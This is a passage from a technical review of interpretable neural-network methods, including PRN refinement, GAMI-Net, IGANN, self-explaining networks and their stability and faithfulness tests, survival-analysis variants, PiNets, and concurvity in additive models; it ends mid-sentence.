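On the diabetes data, refinement raises the anchored model's score by 0.001 and the averaged model's by 0.014. The larger gain is harder to interpret because the copying rules apply only to anchored terms, so the averaged network presumably did not start as an exact copy of its lasso model. Some of the gain may come from that different start. The refined averaged model's 95% confidence interval, 0.852 to 0.955, is also many times wider than the gain.

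Whether refinement raises or lowers AUC on the loan data depends on the source. In the 2023 paper, refinement lowers the anchored model's AUC from 0.818 to 0.809. The thesis reports the same refined value, but its selected model has 14 terms instead of 12 and an AUC of 0.808, so refinement appears to help very slightly. For the averaged version, refinement lowers AUC by 0.002 in the paper and raises it by 0.006 in the thesis. None of these differences is evidence for or against refinement, because there are only 300 test cases and the intervals extend nearly 0.06 on either side.

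The largest apparent gain among the simulated tasks is probably due to a misprint. For the product of three features, the paper and the thesis give the anchored model an AUC of 0.821 before refinement, with an interval from 0.797 to 0.861. Every other interval in that table is centred on its estimate, but this one is centred on 0.829. If 0.829 is the intended figure, refinement raised the AUC by 0.001, not 0.009.

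The best possible AUC is known for the simulated tasks: 0.666 for the circle, 0.671 for "one or the other", 0.817 for "both" and 0.836 for the product. Most of the selected models were already within 0.01 of these values, so refinement had little room to improve them. In "one or the other", the features are also independent, so single-feature curves can't absorb the interaction as they did in the illustration, and the refined network kept its one pair term.

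Accuracy can stay almost constant while the explanation changes. On NASA's space shuttle data, with 14,500 test cases, Walters and colleagues first trained on six features. PRN-Lasso selected a separate curve for each of two sensor readings, x₁ and x₉, and had an AUC of 0.996. When they repeated the whole procedure with only those two features, the AUC was 0.998, but PRN-Lasso selected a curve for x₉ and a pair term for x₁ and x₉, so x₁ affected the prediction only through its interaction with x₉.

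The thesis adds a larger medical test, in which the models predict deaths in hospital using data from 7,532 intensive-care admissions. With the average of each vital sign as input, the source network had a test AUC of 0.802, the refined network 0.805 and PRN-Lasso 0.807. When the inputs also included how much each vital sign varied, the AUCs were 0.815, 0.807 and 0.812 respectively. Walters concludes that retraining brought only a small improvement, and suggests that noise limits what any model can gain beyond the original one- and two-feature terms. But these results don't include the lasso model before refinement, so they can't separate the effect of retraining from that of truncation and selection. The same problem affects the original benchmarks by Lisboa and colleagues, including the large gain on the radar data.

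Some of these models also have plots of their curves before and after retraining. For the intensive-care patients, the curve for the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, slopes steadily downwards in both plots, so the predicted risk of death falls as consciousness improves. Walters describes the changes in shape as small. Lisboa and colleagues found that retraining made the curved effects smoother. Neither quantifies the distance between the old and new curves, and small shifts can add up. If each of five curves rises by 0.2 at a patient's values, the logit rises by 1, which raises a probability of 50% to 73%.

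### Do the refined and source networks agree?

These tests don't show whether the two models agree, because AUC compares each model's predictions with the recorded outcomes, not with the other model's predictions. The thesis also checks calibration, for example whether about 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% die, but that too compares predictions with outcomes.

Walters and colleagues found with McNemar's test that no two models differed significantly on the real data. The test compares how often each model is right when the other is wrong. Suppose two models disagree about 60 of 300 loan applicants, and each is correct on 30 of those. The test shows no difference in accuracy, even though the models make opposite decisions for one applicant in five.

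None of the three works reports a direct measure of agreement between the two networks, such as the correlation between their logits or the share of cases they classify the same way. Either measure would be easy to calculate, since the networks take the same inputs. Ferrere and colleagues made this kind of comparison for truncated models, but those models had not been retrained on outcomes.

One result suggests that refinement can move a model well away from its source. On the loan data, the model that the lasso selected from a support vector machine's anchored terms had 13 terms and an AUC of 0.798. Walters and colleagues built a GANN with that structure, retrained it and ran the lasso again. The refined model had ten single-feature curves and an AUC of 0.812, close to the models that came from the multilayer perceptron. They report that models from all three kinds of source performed similarly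 after retraining and used consistent features. This is good for prediction but counts against agreement with the sources, because if sources that predict differently lead to much the same refined model, that model can't closely match all of them.

The arguments for refinement concern prediction. Lisboa and colleagues argue that it lets the curves fit the data without adjusting for uninformative features and higher-order interactions that the model no longer contains. Walters and colleagues consider the ability to re-estimate the curves without the constraints of the ANOVA framework a potential advantage over additive models from other sources. In the thesis, Walters acknowledges that repeated fitting to the same data can cause overfitting, and recommends validation data for choosing settings and a separate test set for the final model. Under those conditions, Walters expects the repeated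 fits to act as a form of regularisation because each one forces the model into a simpler form.

This is a good argument for deploying the refined network. If a hospital does so, the refined curves show exactly how the network computes each patient's risk, and the source network no longer matters. But if the hospital keeps using the source network and shows doctors the refined curves as its explanation, refinement may make that explanation worse. Suppose the source network has learned a spurious bump in the effect of age. Training on outcomes can flatten the bump, which makes the curve describe the disease better but hides something that still affects the source network's predictions. To explain the source network, a designer could retrain the additive network on the source's logits instead of the outcomes. Even then, as the illustration with correlated features showed, the curves can match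 the source network's predictions for most people and be wrong about how it responds to a single feature.

### GAMI-Net: limiting overlap during training

A PRN gives up the ANOVA conditions during retraining and restores them by decomposing the network again. GAMI-Net, a GANN with pair terms and no source network, instead discourages overlap between terms while it trains. Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto (2020), in *GAMI-Net*, train it in three stages:

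1. All single-feature subnetworks train together, with the pair terms held at zero. The method ranks the resulting curves by how much they vary, adds them one at a time, and keeps the smallest set whose validation loss is within 1% of the best.
2. Small decision trees test which pairs help to predict the remaining errors. Only pairs with at least one surviving single-feature curve can enter. Up to 20 pair subnetworks then train while the single-feature curves stay fixed, and the method prunes them in the same way.
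3. All surviving subnetworks train together for a shorter time.

The last stage trains the curves and pair terms jointly, so that both can adjust. It is a counterpart of PRN refinement, and Yang and colleagues give similar reasons for it. Removing weak terms can bias those that remain, and fitting the pair terms while the curves were fixed may limit accuracy.

It would also let them trade effects, as the three blocks of a PRN pair do. To limit this, Yang and colleagues add a penalty that they call *marginal clarity*. For a curve hⱼ and a pair term fⱼₖ that share feature j, it is

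Ω(hⱼ, fⱼₖ) = |(1/n) Σ hⱼ(xⱼ) fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)|

where the sum runs over the n training cases. The penalty is zero when the curve and the pair term are uncorrelated, since the method centres both. The training loss includes the sum of these penalties, multiplied by a strength λ.

Yang and colleagues varied λ on records of 45,211 bank clients, predicting which of them would take out a term deposit:

| λ | Test AUC | Total overlap |
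|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 93.34% | 1.509 |
| 0.01 | 93.38% | 0.074 |
| 0.1 | 93.33% | 0.028 |
| 1 | 91.85% | 0.0015 |

Raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.1 cut the overlap by a factor of more than 50 and left the AUC almost unchanged. Accuracy alone would therefore not favour either model, but a reader could take the low-overlap model's plots at face value much more safely. At λ = 1, the penalty began to make the predictions worse. The pattern was the same for hourly bicycle rentals, where the error barely changed up to λ = 0.1 and rose modestly at λ = 1.

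GAMI-Net also recovered known effects on simulated data. The outcome depended on six of 100 features, through two single-feature effects and two interactions, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 cases, GAMI-Net found both interacting pairs and correctly gave all six features a curve, since the interactions contained single-feature effects that the ANOVA decomposition assigns to separate curves. Its typical test error was 1.04, close to the noise level, compared with 1.63 for XGBoost and 2.62 for a multilayer perceptron. The experiments compare different penalties and rules for admitting pairs, but not models with and without the final joint training, so they don't show how much that stage contributes.

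The penalty can miss a single-feature effect that has ended up in a pair term. It compares the pair term only with the curve that the network has learned, whereas Hooker's condition requires the pair term to be uncorrelated with every possible curve in the same feature. Suppose the curve for x₁ is a straight line and the pair term is x₁x₂ + 0.5(x₁² − 1), where the features are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. The term 0.5(x₁² − 1) depends on x₁ alone, so it belongs in x₁'s curve, but it is uncorrelated with a straight line, so the penalty is zero. If pruning has removed a feature's own curve, the penalty has no curve to compare with the pair term, so it can't detect that feature's separate effect there. Decomposing the finished network, as PRN-Lasso does, would find the misplaced effect in both cases.

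### IGANN: starting from straight lines

Kraus, Tschernutter and colleagues (2024) introduced IGANN in *Interpretable generalized additive neural networks*. Whereas a PRN adjusts curves taken from a flexible network, IGANN starts with linear effects and adds nonlinearity by *boosting*. It repeatedly fits small networks to the remaining errors and adds their outputs to the model.

The method draws on extreme learning machines, networks whose hidden-layer weights keep their random starting values. Only the output weights are fitted, and because the output is linear in them, each step is a regularised linear regression. According to Kraus and colleagues, training time therefore grows in proportion to the number of cases. They also analysed how quickly the shape functions can change during training, and applied the method to credit scoring and predicting criminal reoffending, among other tasks.

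Boosting methods usually add only a fraction of each correction. In an ideal case, the true effect is a parabola, the linear start is flat, each small network fits the remaining error perfectly, and the model adds 10% of each network's output. After one step the curve has 10% of the parabola's bend. After ten steps it has 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%, and after 30 steps 96%. If validation error stops improving early, training can stop with the curve still nearly straight, so strong curvature appears only where several rounds of fitting supported it.

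The starting point can influence the result in both methods, especially where the data are too sparse to correct it. If few patients are over 90, an IGANN age curve will probably stay close to a straight line in that range, while a refined PRN curve will probably keep much of whatever shape it had in the source network.

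## What happens when SENN explanations are tested?

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wanted explanations to be understandable, to score features by their real importance, and to stay similar when the input changes slightly. They judged understandability by looking at examples and devised a numerical test for each of the other two.

They also checked that SENN predicts well. On MNIST's handwritten digits, the network whose explanations they display scored 99.03%, compared with 99.11% without the penalty and 98.7% with the strongest penalty. On COMPAS records, after they removed people whose label differed from that of most otherwise identical people, SENN scored 82.02% and logistic regression 78.54%. On CIFAR10's small colour photographs, SENN scored 78.56%, which they considered on par with other models of its size.

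### Switching off a coefficient

The faithfulness test removes one feature at a time, records how far the predicted probability drops, and correlates these drops with the relevance scores. For SENN, the scores are the coefficients θᵢ. A correlation near 1 means that features with high scores caused large drops. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used this test to compare SENN with LIME and SHAP on four small tabular datasets (ionosphere, heart, diabetes and abalone) and reported that SENN did better.

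Removing a feature from most models requires a substitute value, such as a black pixel or an average, but for SENN, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set the feature's coefficient to zero. They consider this more reliable because it removes only one term and doesn't create a strange input. But when the output is a sum, setting θᵢ to zero lowers it by exactly θᵢhᵢ, whatever the coefficients are, so the model's design partly guarantees success on this test. LIME and SHAP don't have this advantage, because the model doesn't compute its output from their scores.

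Suppose a network has learned f = x₂ + x₁x₂. At (2, 3) the output is 9. The coefficients (x₂, 1) and (0, 1 + x₁) both compute this function:

| | θ = (x₂, 1) | θ = (0, 1 + x₁) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients of x₁ and x₂ | 3 and 1 | 0 and 3 |
| Drop after setting each coefficient to zero | 6 and 3 | 0 and 9 |
| Drop after setting each feature to zero | 6 and 9 | 6 and 9 |

If we set coefficients to zero, both versions get a correlation of 1, although they rank the features in opposite orders. (With only two features, the correlation is always 1 or −1 unless there is a tie.) If we set the features themselves to zero, the output drops by the same amounts in both versions because they compute the same function, and the correlation for the version with coefficients 3 and 1 is now −1. Its x₂ term contributes only 3, but x₂ is also the coefficient of x₁, so setting x₂ to zero removes the whole output.

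The other version ranks the features correctly but gives x₁ a score of zero, even though removing x₁ lowers the output by 6. Subhash and colleagues describe a criterion from Nguyen and Martínez that would detect this error: the features scored zero should be the ones the model does not depend on.

Even a transparent model can fail the SENN test, because the test compares each drop with the coefficient rather than with the contribution. For the linear model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at (3, 1, −1), the coefficients are 1, 2 and 3, but the contributions are 3, 2 and −3, and their correlation is −0.93. Elbaghdadi, Hussain and colleagues (2020), who tried to reproduce SENN in *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, noted that relevance scores make no sense without the concept values they multiply.

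Using probabilities also distorts the comparison. If two contributions of 5 and 3 sum to a logit of 8, removing the larger one lowers the probability by about 4.7 percentage points, while removing the smaller one lowers it by only 0.6. Because these drops are not proportional to the contributions, the correlation can be below 1 even when every contribution is exact.

Setting a feature to zero also has drawbacks, since the resulting input may be unlike anything in the training data, but it is at least a test the explanation can fail. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, a 2024 benchmark of explanation methods and metrics, includes a test that replaces selected features with baseline values and correlates the predicted logits with the explanation. In a SENN, replacing features would change the coefficients as well as the terms.

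Setting a coefficient to zero correctly measures only how much one term added to one prediction. The formula already gives that amount, so no experiment is necessary.

### Small changes to the input

For stability, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola search the neighbourhood of an input x for the point x′ that maximises

‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

The stability measure is the largest change in the coefficients θ per unit of change in the concepts h, an estimate of a local Lipschitz constant. Lower values mean more stable explanations. For methods that explain raw inputs, the explanation replaces θ and the input replaces h.

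For one image of a seven, SENN scored 0.01, LIME 6.23 and five other methods between 0.91 and 1.66. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola probably searched most thoroughly for SENN's worst point, because they could follow gradients to it. For the other methods they had to try points one by one, limited to 40 tries for LIME and 200 for the rest. A better search could only have made the other methods' scores worse. They also added faint noise to a digit, which changed an ordinary image network's predicted probability by at most 0.0001 but visibly changed the post-hoc explanations.

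However, the sizes of these numbers are not comparable, because SENN's score measures change per unit of concept, while the others measure change per unit of pixel brightness. If we make every concept ten times larger and every coefficient ten times smaller, all contributions and predictions stay the same, but the SENN score falls by a factor of 100.

Comparing SENN with and without its penalty is more informative. On MNIST, explanations without the penalty varied a lot under slight changes to the same image and sometimes contradicted one another. A penalty of λ = 0.0002 made them more stable. The penalised network also gave more consistent explanations for two people in the COMPAS data who differed only in the variable for race. That is an improvement only if the network treats the two people alike, because otherwise faithful explanations should differ between them.

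Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, pointed out that an explanation consists of coefficients and concepts, but the stability requirement covers only the coefficients. They looked for small changes to an image that changed the concepts but not the predicted label. The stability score cannot detect this problem, because when the concepts change a lot and the coefficients barely change, the denominator grows and the score improves.

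They trained a SENN with 12 concepts on handwritten digits and allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3. If pixels range from 0 to 1, as is usual in such attacks, this is 30% of the distance from black to white, so the changes may be visible. They then searched for changes to an image of a nine that would bring its concept values as close as possible to those of a two, with a penalty for changing the predicted label. The altered image still looked like a nine and the network still classified it as a nine, but its concept values resembled those of the two.

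Zheng and colleagues then measured distances between concept values across the whole test set. An altered image was usually closer to some image of a different digit than unaltered images are to their nearest neighbour of the same digit. The attack used only 100 randomly chosen target images, while the search for same-digit neighbours covered the entire test set.

They also attacked PrototypeDL, a network that measures an image's distance to learned example digits, or prototypes, and combines these distances with fixed coefficients. Because its coefficients never change, its stability score is a perfect zero. Using 15 prototypes, Zheng and colleagues list the distances for five images before and after the attack:

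| Image | Nearest prototype of the same digit, before | After | Nearest prototype overall, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.23 | 1.12 | a zero, at 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.73 | a two, at 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.47 | 0.91 | a zero, at 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.78 | a zero, at 0.51 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.95 | a seven, at 0.95 |

In four of the five cases, the explanation now pointed to the wrong digit while the prediction stayed right.

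SENN's explanation remains faithful to the deployed model under this attack, because the network did compute those concept values for the altered image and add up those terms. But the attack shows that the concept values don't have a stable meaning for a reader. It also depends on the concepts being learned. In a SENN for tabular data, the concepts are the features themselves, so they can't change unless a feature such as a patient's age or blood pressure does.

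Zheng and colleagues had expected the coefficients to respond as if the image were a two, but they were generally unaffected. The network therefore combined roughly the coefficients of a nine with roughly the concept values of a two, and it still answered "nine". This suggests that the coefficients largely decided the label by themselves. That is awkward for SENNs with learned concepts, because a reader who studies the concepts to find out why the network chose "nine" may not find the reason there.

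Zheng and colleagues propose training on such altered images, or adding a stability requirement for the concepts as well.

### Trying to reproduce the explanations

Elbaghdadi and colleagues, graduate students at the University of Amsterdam, rewrote SENN from the description in the paper. A public implementation existed, but it was unofficial and seemed to contain a major bug. The students reached 98.9% accuracy on MNIST and 80.9% on COMPAS, close to the original figures. They cautioned that both tasks are easy, so these results don't establish that SENN can match the best unrestricted models.

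They could not reproduce two other results. Strengthening the penalty reduced accuracy significantly more than the original paper reports. Good explanations were also rare, and the examples they found that made sense were not representative. But they thought it might be "too harsh and unfair" to call the original results invalid, because many details can influence such experiments and judging an explanation is subjective.

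They blamed the concepts more than the coefficients. Each concept is interpreted from the images that activate it most, but one could equally show those that activate it least and arrive at a different interpretation. The sparsity constraint also does not stop one concept from mixing properties such as thickness and roundness.

Elbaghdadi and colleagues therefore replaced the autoencoder with a variational one, which encourages concepts to vary independently. They displayed each concept by changing its value in steps and decoding each step into an image. One concept controlled a digit's width and another its angle. The explanations improved, but some concepts still overlapped.

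*Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited*, a similar project, used one variational autoencoder for style, such as the slant of the handwriting, and another for concepts relevant to the label. The model's accuracy was comparable to SENN's for penalties from 0.0001 to 1. It produced better images than SENN when decoding concept values with added noise, but showed no clear improvement in the overlap between concepts.

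Gandini and Genoni's University of Trento course paper, *Evaluating Explainable AI. A Comparative Study of SENN, IG, and LIME* (2024–2025), was more critical. Their SENN also scored 98.9% on MNIST, but they judged its explanations not meaningful and found LIME and Integrated Gradients, another post-hoc method, more faithful and easier to interpret. Their assessment was mainly qualitative, and because they built on the Amsterdam code, it isn't a fully independent replication. All three projects tested learned concepts on images, and their criticisms of these concepts don't apply to tables of named features.

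### SENNs and additive networks on survival data

A direct comparison on tabular data comes from survival analysis, which studies the time until an event such as death. Its standard regression, the Cox model, assumes that a person's momentary risk is

baseline risk at time t × exp(f(x))

where f is a weighted sum of the features. Alabdallah, Hamed and colleagues (2024), in *CoxSE*, replaced this sum with four kinds of neural network:

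- DeepSurv is an unrestricted network, which they explain with SHAP.
- CoxNAM is a GANN with one curve per feature.
- CoxSE is a SENN with raw features and the usual penalty, plus a lasso-type penalty on its coefficients.
- CoxSENAM is a hybrid with the same penalties, in which each coefficient depends only on its own feature. It is a GANN written in SENN form.

They measured accuracy with the C-index, the probability that the model gives the higher risk to whichever of two people has the event first. Like the AUC, it is 50% for guessing. The simulated datasets each had 50,000 cases and three features:

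| Data | Linear Cox model | DeepSurv | CoxNAM | CoxSENAM | CoxSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, linear | 67.67 | 67.68 | 67.67 | 67.67 | 67.68 |
| Simulated, curved | 50.07 | 75.30 | 75.30 | 75.31 | 75.29 |
| Simulated, curved with an interaction | 50.01 | 77.92 | 70.84 | 70.93 | 77.93 |
| Blood-protein study (7,874 people) | 78.33 | 78.45 | 78.59 | 78.51 | 78.57 |
| US cancer registry (458,117 patients) | 80.05 | 84.35 | 83.86 | 83.85 | 84.37 |

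CoxSE matched the unrestricted network on every dataset. The additive models scored about seven points below it when the data contained an interaction, and about half a point below it on the cancer registry.

To test stability, Alabdallah and colleagues measured the angle between each case's explanation and those of its neighbours. They used the angle because only the order of risks matters in a Cox model. CoxSE and CoxSENAM were the most stable after the linear model, and they attribute this to the penalty on the gap between coefficients and slopes. But the tuned penalty strength for CoxSE was 0.5 on the linear data and at most 0.00004 on the other four datasets. If the stability test used these settings, the penalty probably had little influence wherever the data were not linear. Such weak settings are to be expected there, because the penalty pulls a SENN towards a straight line.

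The comparison also mixes two kinds of explanation. CoxSE's explanations are coefficients, while those from CoxNAM and SHAP are contributions. For example, in the linear model x₁ + x₂, two similar people at (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1) both have coefficients (1, 1), so the angle between their explanations is zero. Their contributions are (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1), which are 90 degrees apart. The same model therefore appears perfectly stable when we compare coefficients and very unstable when we compare contributions, so some of CoxSE's advantage may come from this difference.

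The paper's criticism of GANNs has a similar problem. On the linear data, CoxNAM was as accurate as the other models but ranked the three features in the wrong order. Alabdallah and colleagues conclude that an additive structure doesn't guarantee correct explanations. But they ranked features by the average absolute size of their contributions, which makes sense only for centred curves. The three true effects were 0.44x₀, 0.66x₁ and 0.88x₂. If the features are standardised, the average absolute sizes of these effects are about 0.35, 0.53 and 0.70. Adding 1 to the curve for x₀ raises its average to about 1.0 and makes the weakest feature look strongest. A Cox model is especially prone to this because adding a constant to f doesn't change the model's fit.

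Uncentred curves could also explain why CoxNAM's explanations matched its SHAP values less closely than CoxSE's did. In an additive model, SHAP values calculated as if the features were independent equal the centred heights of the curves.

Additive models did better when most features were irrelevant. Alabdallah and colleagues simulated datasets of 1,000 to 50,000 cases with ten features, only two of which affected the risk, and divided the contributions of the relevant features by those of the irrelevant ones. CoxNAM and CoxSE had similar ratios on the smallest and largest datasets, but CoxNAM did better on those in between, and CoxSENAM did best. The researchers' explanation is that an irrelevant feature adds noise to CoxNAM only through its own term, which is easy to shrink, whereas in CoxSE every feature helps to compute every coefficient.

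Strengthening the lasso-type penalty helped CoxSENAM but had no visible effect on CoxSE. The ratio may even make CoxSE look better than it is. For example, if CoxSE's coefficient for x₀ is 3x₀ + 0.5x₉, the irrelevant feature x₉ affects the prediction, but the ratio includes that effect in x₀'s contribution.

### Exact but meaningless explanations

More recently, Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, questioned the benefit of learned concepts. They observe that an ordinary network already ends with a weighted sum of learned features, so a reader has one black box to interpret. A SENN with learned concepts has two, one for the concepts and one for the coefficients, so they call its added value "questionable". Their pointwise-interpretable network (PiNet) multiplies varying coefficients by features that the user chooses. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had already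 allowed for raw or expert-designed features, so the criticism applies to SENN's image experiments rather than to the general definition. PiNets also drop SENN's penalty, and by default they are trained only to predict accurately.

Lobet and Chiaromonte judge explanations by four criteria:

- A *meaningful* explanation picks out what is really relevant. They compare it with a known correct answer, multiplying the share of relevant signal that it detects by the share of irrelevant signal that it leaves out.
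- An *aligned* explanation directly produces the prediction through a simple operation on interpretable features. The design of the network ensures this, so there is nothing to measure.
- A *robust* explanation does not depend on irrelevant context.
- A *sufficient* explanation contains enough information to recover the prediction.

One test of robustness and sufficiency multiplies the input by the explanation, feeds the result back into the network and measures how far accuracy falls. Unlike SENN's removal test, this makes the network recompute its coefficients, so an explanation can fail even though its terms sum to the network's original output.

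In the main PiNet experiment, networks had to detect whether simple generated images contained a triangle. The experiment compared 30 trained networks of each type with Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method that uses gradients to highlight image regions. One PiNet, whose component for producing coefficients was too simple, classified the images accurately, but its explanations located the triangles hardly better than chance. Its explanations were still perfectly aligned, because the network computed each prediction by adding up the terms they listed. SENN's removal test would not have revealed the problem, since deleting any term would still change the output by exactly that term's value.

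PiNets with a component better suited to images highlighted the triangles much more accurately. They beat Grad-CAM without further adjustment, but standard PiNets no longer matched it once Lobet and Chiaromonte had chosen the best cut-off between relevant and irrelevant pixels for each method. Matching Grad-CAM then required changes such as averaging ten networks or penalising explanations that change when the network sees only the highlighted pixels. That penalty directly rewards doing well on the feedback test, so better scores there are partly a result of training for the test. The best results came from showing the network the correct pixels for 25 training images, about 3% of the total.

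In a second experiment, PiNets learned to map floods from satellite images. The training labels gave only the number of flooded and dry pixels in each image, not their locations. The network's map of the water had an overlap score of 0.256, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.332 for a network trained on maps labelled pixel by pixel. For dry land, the scores were 0.819 and 0.814. This is good evidence that a suitable design can lead to meaningful explanations without direct supervision. But the flood model replaced the features with ones, so its prediction was the sum of its coefficients. Such an explanation shows where the network predicted water, but not which measurements led to that prediction.

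Lobet and Chiaromonte consider multiplication by the actual feature values essential for tabular data, because it keeps each coefficient paired with its feature. This pairing doesn't ensure that a coefficient reflects its feature's effect. Wherever x₁ is not zero, a network can compute any function f by giving x₁ the coefficient f(x)/x₁ and every other feature a coefficient of zero. The explanation is then perfectly aligned, but it attributes the whole prediction to x₁, even if f doesn't depend on x₁.

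## Can different curves give the same predictions?

When every feature can vary while the others stay fixed, a GANN's function determines each centred curve. But features in real data tend to vary together, and two GANNs with very different curves can then make the same predictions for every person in the dataset.

A curve is *identifiable* if replacing it with a different curve would always change the model's predictions, however the rest of the model changed to compensate. Centring fixes the height of each curve, but not its shape when features depend on each other.

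### When one feature determines another

Suppose x₁ is a patient's deviation from a healthy weight, and x₂ is a severity score that the hospital calculates as x₁². For any additive model f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) and any number c, we can add c·x₁² to the first curve and subtract c·x₂ from the second. The changes cancel because x₂ = x₁², so every patient's prediction stays the same. The table shows a model that uses only the score, followed by the models we get from it with c = 1 and c = 2. We leave the curves uncentred to keep the numbers simple.

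| c | Weight curve | Score curve | Prediction at (1, 1) | At (2, 4) | At (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | x₂ | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | x₁² | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 2x₁² | −x₂ | 1 | 4 | −1 |

All three models make the same predictions for the hospital's patients, so any accuracy test on those patients gives the same result for each model. But a higher score raises the predicted risk in the first model, has no effect in the second and lowers the risk in the third. If the hospital changes its formula and a patient's score rises from 1 to 3, the three predictions for that patient become 3, 1 and −1.

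If deviations above and below the healthy weight are equally common and equally large, the correlation between x₁ and x₁² is zero, so an ordinary correlation table would not reveal that the two are related.

Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, call *concurvity* perfect when some set of curves, not all zero, adds up to a constant for every case in the data. Here x₁² and −x₂ form such a set. If only straight lines count as curves, the definition reduces to multicollinearity, the problem that redundant features cause in linear regression. More flexible curves can offset each other in more ways. In forecasting, for example, a pattern that repeats every day also repeats every week, so a flexible weekly curve can copy any part of the daily one. When Siems and colleagues gave both patterns 400 wave frequencies, the model learned rapid daily and weekly oscillations that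 cancelled each other.

### When the dependence is only approximate

Suppose nurses now estimate the score by eye, so that x₂ = x₁² + e, where e is an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The predictions of the first and third models then differ by 2e, typically about 0.2. If the first model is the true relation and the outcome has noise with a standard deviation of 1, choosing the third model raises the mean squared error only from 1 to 1.04.

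Enough data will still separate the curves. In a regression on x₁² and x₂, the standard error of the score's coefficient is about 1/(0.1√n) for n patients. With 100 patients, the 95% interval extends about 2 in each direction, so it can easily include both +1 and −1. With 10,000 patients, it extends only 0.2. In small samples, the penalties, starting weights and fitting method strongly influence which curves appear.

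Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, derived a general limit on this kind of error. They assume that the true relation is β₀ + f_X(X) + f_Z(Z), with both effects centred. In their applications X is an image, but the result also covers the case where X is one feature and Z is another. Let ρ be the highest correlation that any function of X can have with any function of Z. Then

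mean squared error of the fitted effect of X ≤ excess prediction error / (1 − ρ²)

where the excess prediction error is the part of the test error that noise does not explain. For the third model in the score example, the excess is 0.04. If x₁ follows a standard normal distribution, the centred weight curve has a mean squared error of 8, which is 200 times as large. The limit permits this because x₁² and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9975, so the factor 1/(1 − ρ²) is at least 201. With ρ = 0.5 the factor would be only 1.33, and a model that predicts well would have to have roughly the right curves.

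Pfeuffer and colleagues distinguish two kinds of concurvity. *Population concurvity* means that some function of X equals some function of Z for everyone who could enter the sample, as with the calculated score. Then ρ = 1 and more data of the same kind can't help. *Empirical concurvity* belongs to a particular sample and type of model. Suppose 100 patients all have different ages and cholesterol levels. A flexible enough age curve can take any value for each patient, so it can match any cholesterol curve across the whole sample. Part of the effect can therefore move from one curve to the other without changing the predictions on the training data, even if age and cholesterol are unrelated. More patients or less flexible curves can solve this problem.

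### Effects of features that are missing

An identifiable curve can still mislead if the model leaves out a feature that matters. Pfeuffer and colleagues prove that the best model without Z learns

f_X(X) + E[f_Z(Z) | X]

The second part, which statisticians call omitted variable bias, is the average effect of the missing feature among cases with that value of X. This bias raised the slope of x₁ from 1 to 1.15 in the earlier example where the lasso dropped a correlated feature. The new slope is right for predicting from x₁ alone, but it overstates the effect of changing x₁ while x₂ stays fixed.

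In one simulation, the outcome depended on an image and a variable Z, and a stripe in the image carried partial information about Z but had no effect of its own. A network trained only on the image used information about Z from it, and the resulting bias did not shrink as the training set grew. Including Z as a separate additive term removed the bias, unless the stripe reproduced Z exactly.

To limit empirical concurvity, they first train the network without Z on one part of the data, then use the other part to re-estimate only the last layer, with Z included and a penalty on large weights. They also applied this to predicting high alcohol consumption from brain scans, using training data resampled to create a misleading link with age. On test data without that link, an ordinary network had an AUC of 0.614 when trained on the resampled data and 0.702 when trained on balanced data. Controlling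 for age in the last layer raised the AUC from 0.614 to 0.686. Methods that instead removed the correlation with age after training reached at most 0.642.

### A penalty on correlated curves

The best-known attempt to prevent exchanges during training is the penalty of Siems and colleagues. For p features it is

R = 2/(p(p − 1)) × Σᵢ<ⱼ |Corr(fᵢ(xᵢ), fⱼ(xⱼ))|

The penalty R is the absolute correlation between the outputs of two features' curves, averaged over all pairs of features. Training minimises the prediction error plus λR. R compares single-feature curves with each other, whereas GAMI-Net's penalty compares them with pair terms.

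Siems and colleagues first tested the penalty on data where the outcome equals x₁, and a second feature, x₂, is irrelevant. When the features were independent, the penalty changed almost nothing. When their correlation was 0.9, the penalised model usually kept x₁, which was correct. When they were identical, the ordinary model used both, while the penalised model used only one, depending on its random starting weights. In a second test, x₁ was a standard normal variable and x₂ was its absolute value. The features were uncorrelated, but the ordinary model's two curves had a correlation of 0.92. The penalty reduced this to −0.03 with little loss of accuracy.

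They then trained additive networks on six real datasets. On California house prices, lowering R from about 0.2 to 0.05 raised the root-mean-square error on validation data from 0.59 to 0.66. In a closer comparison with 60 random starts for each setting, the test error was about 0.58 without the penalty and 0.64 with it. They consider this loss of accuracy small, but the squared error rose by about 22%. The importance of each feature varied less between runs with the penalty. The contributions of households and population, which had largely cancelled each other without the penalty, became small. The curve for median income, which is mostly uncorrelated with the other features, hardly changed.

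The penalty does not make the curves identifiable. In the severity-score table, R is zero for the first and second models if we count a flat curve as uncorrelated with everything, so the penalty excludes only the third. Siems and colleagues prove that no set of uncorrelated curves can cancel out completely, but two different sets of uncorrelated curves can still give the same predictions. Their own results also show this, since the importance of longitude and latitude fell into two clusters under the penalty because some runs relied more on longitude and others more on latitude.

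Reducing the correlation between the curves can also remove a real effect. Suppose the outcome is x₁ + x₂ and the standardised features have a correlation of 0.5. If the curves are straight lines, their correlation can be brought to zero only by flattening one of them. The best-fitting line for the other feature then has a slope of 1.5, although its true slope is 1, and the flattened feature appears irrelevant.

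Later tests gave mixed results. *Breaking the Black Box* (2025) used the penalty in a model of earthquake shaking. Several strongly correlated components became only moderately correlated, but the highest remaining correlation was 0.961, partly because the design merges some outputs.

Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, tried the penalty on
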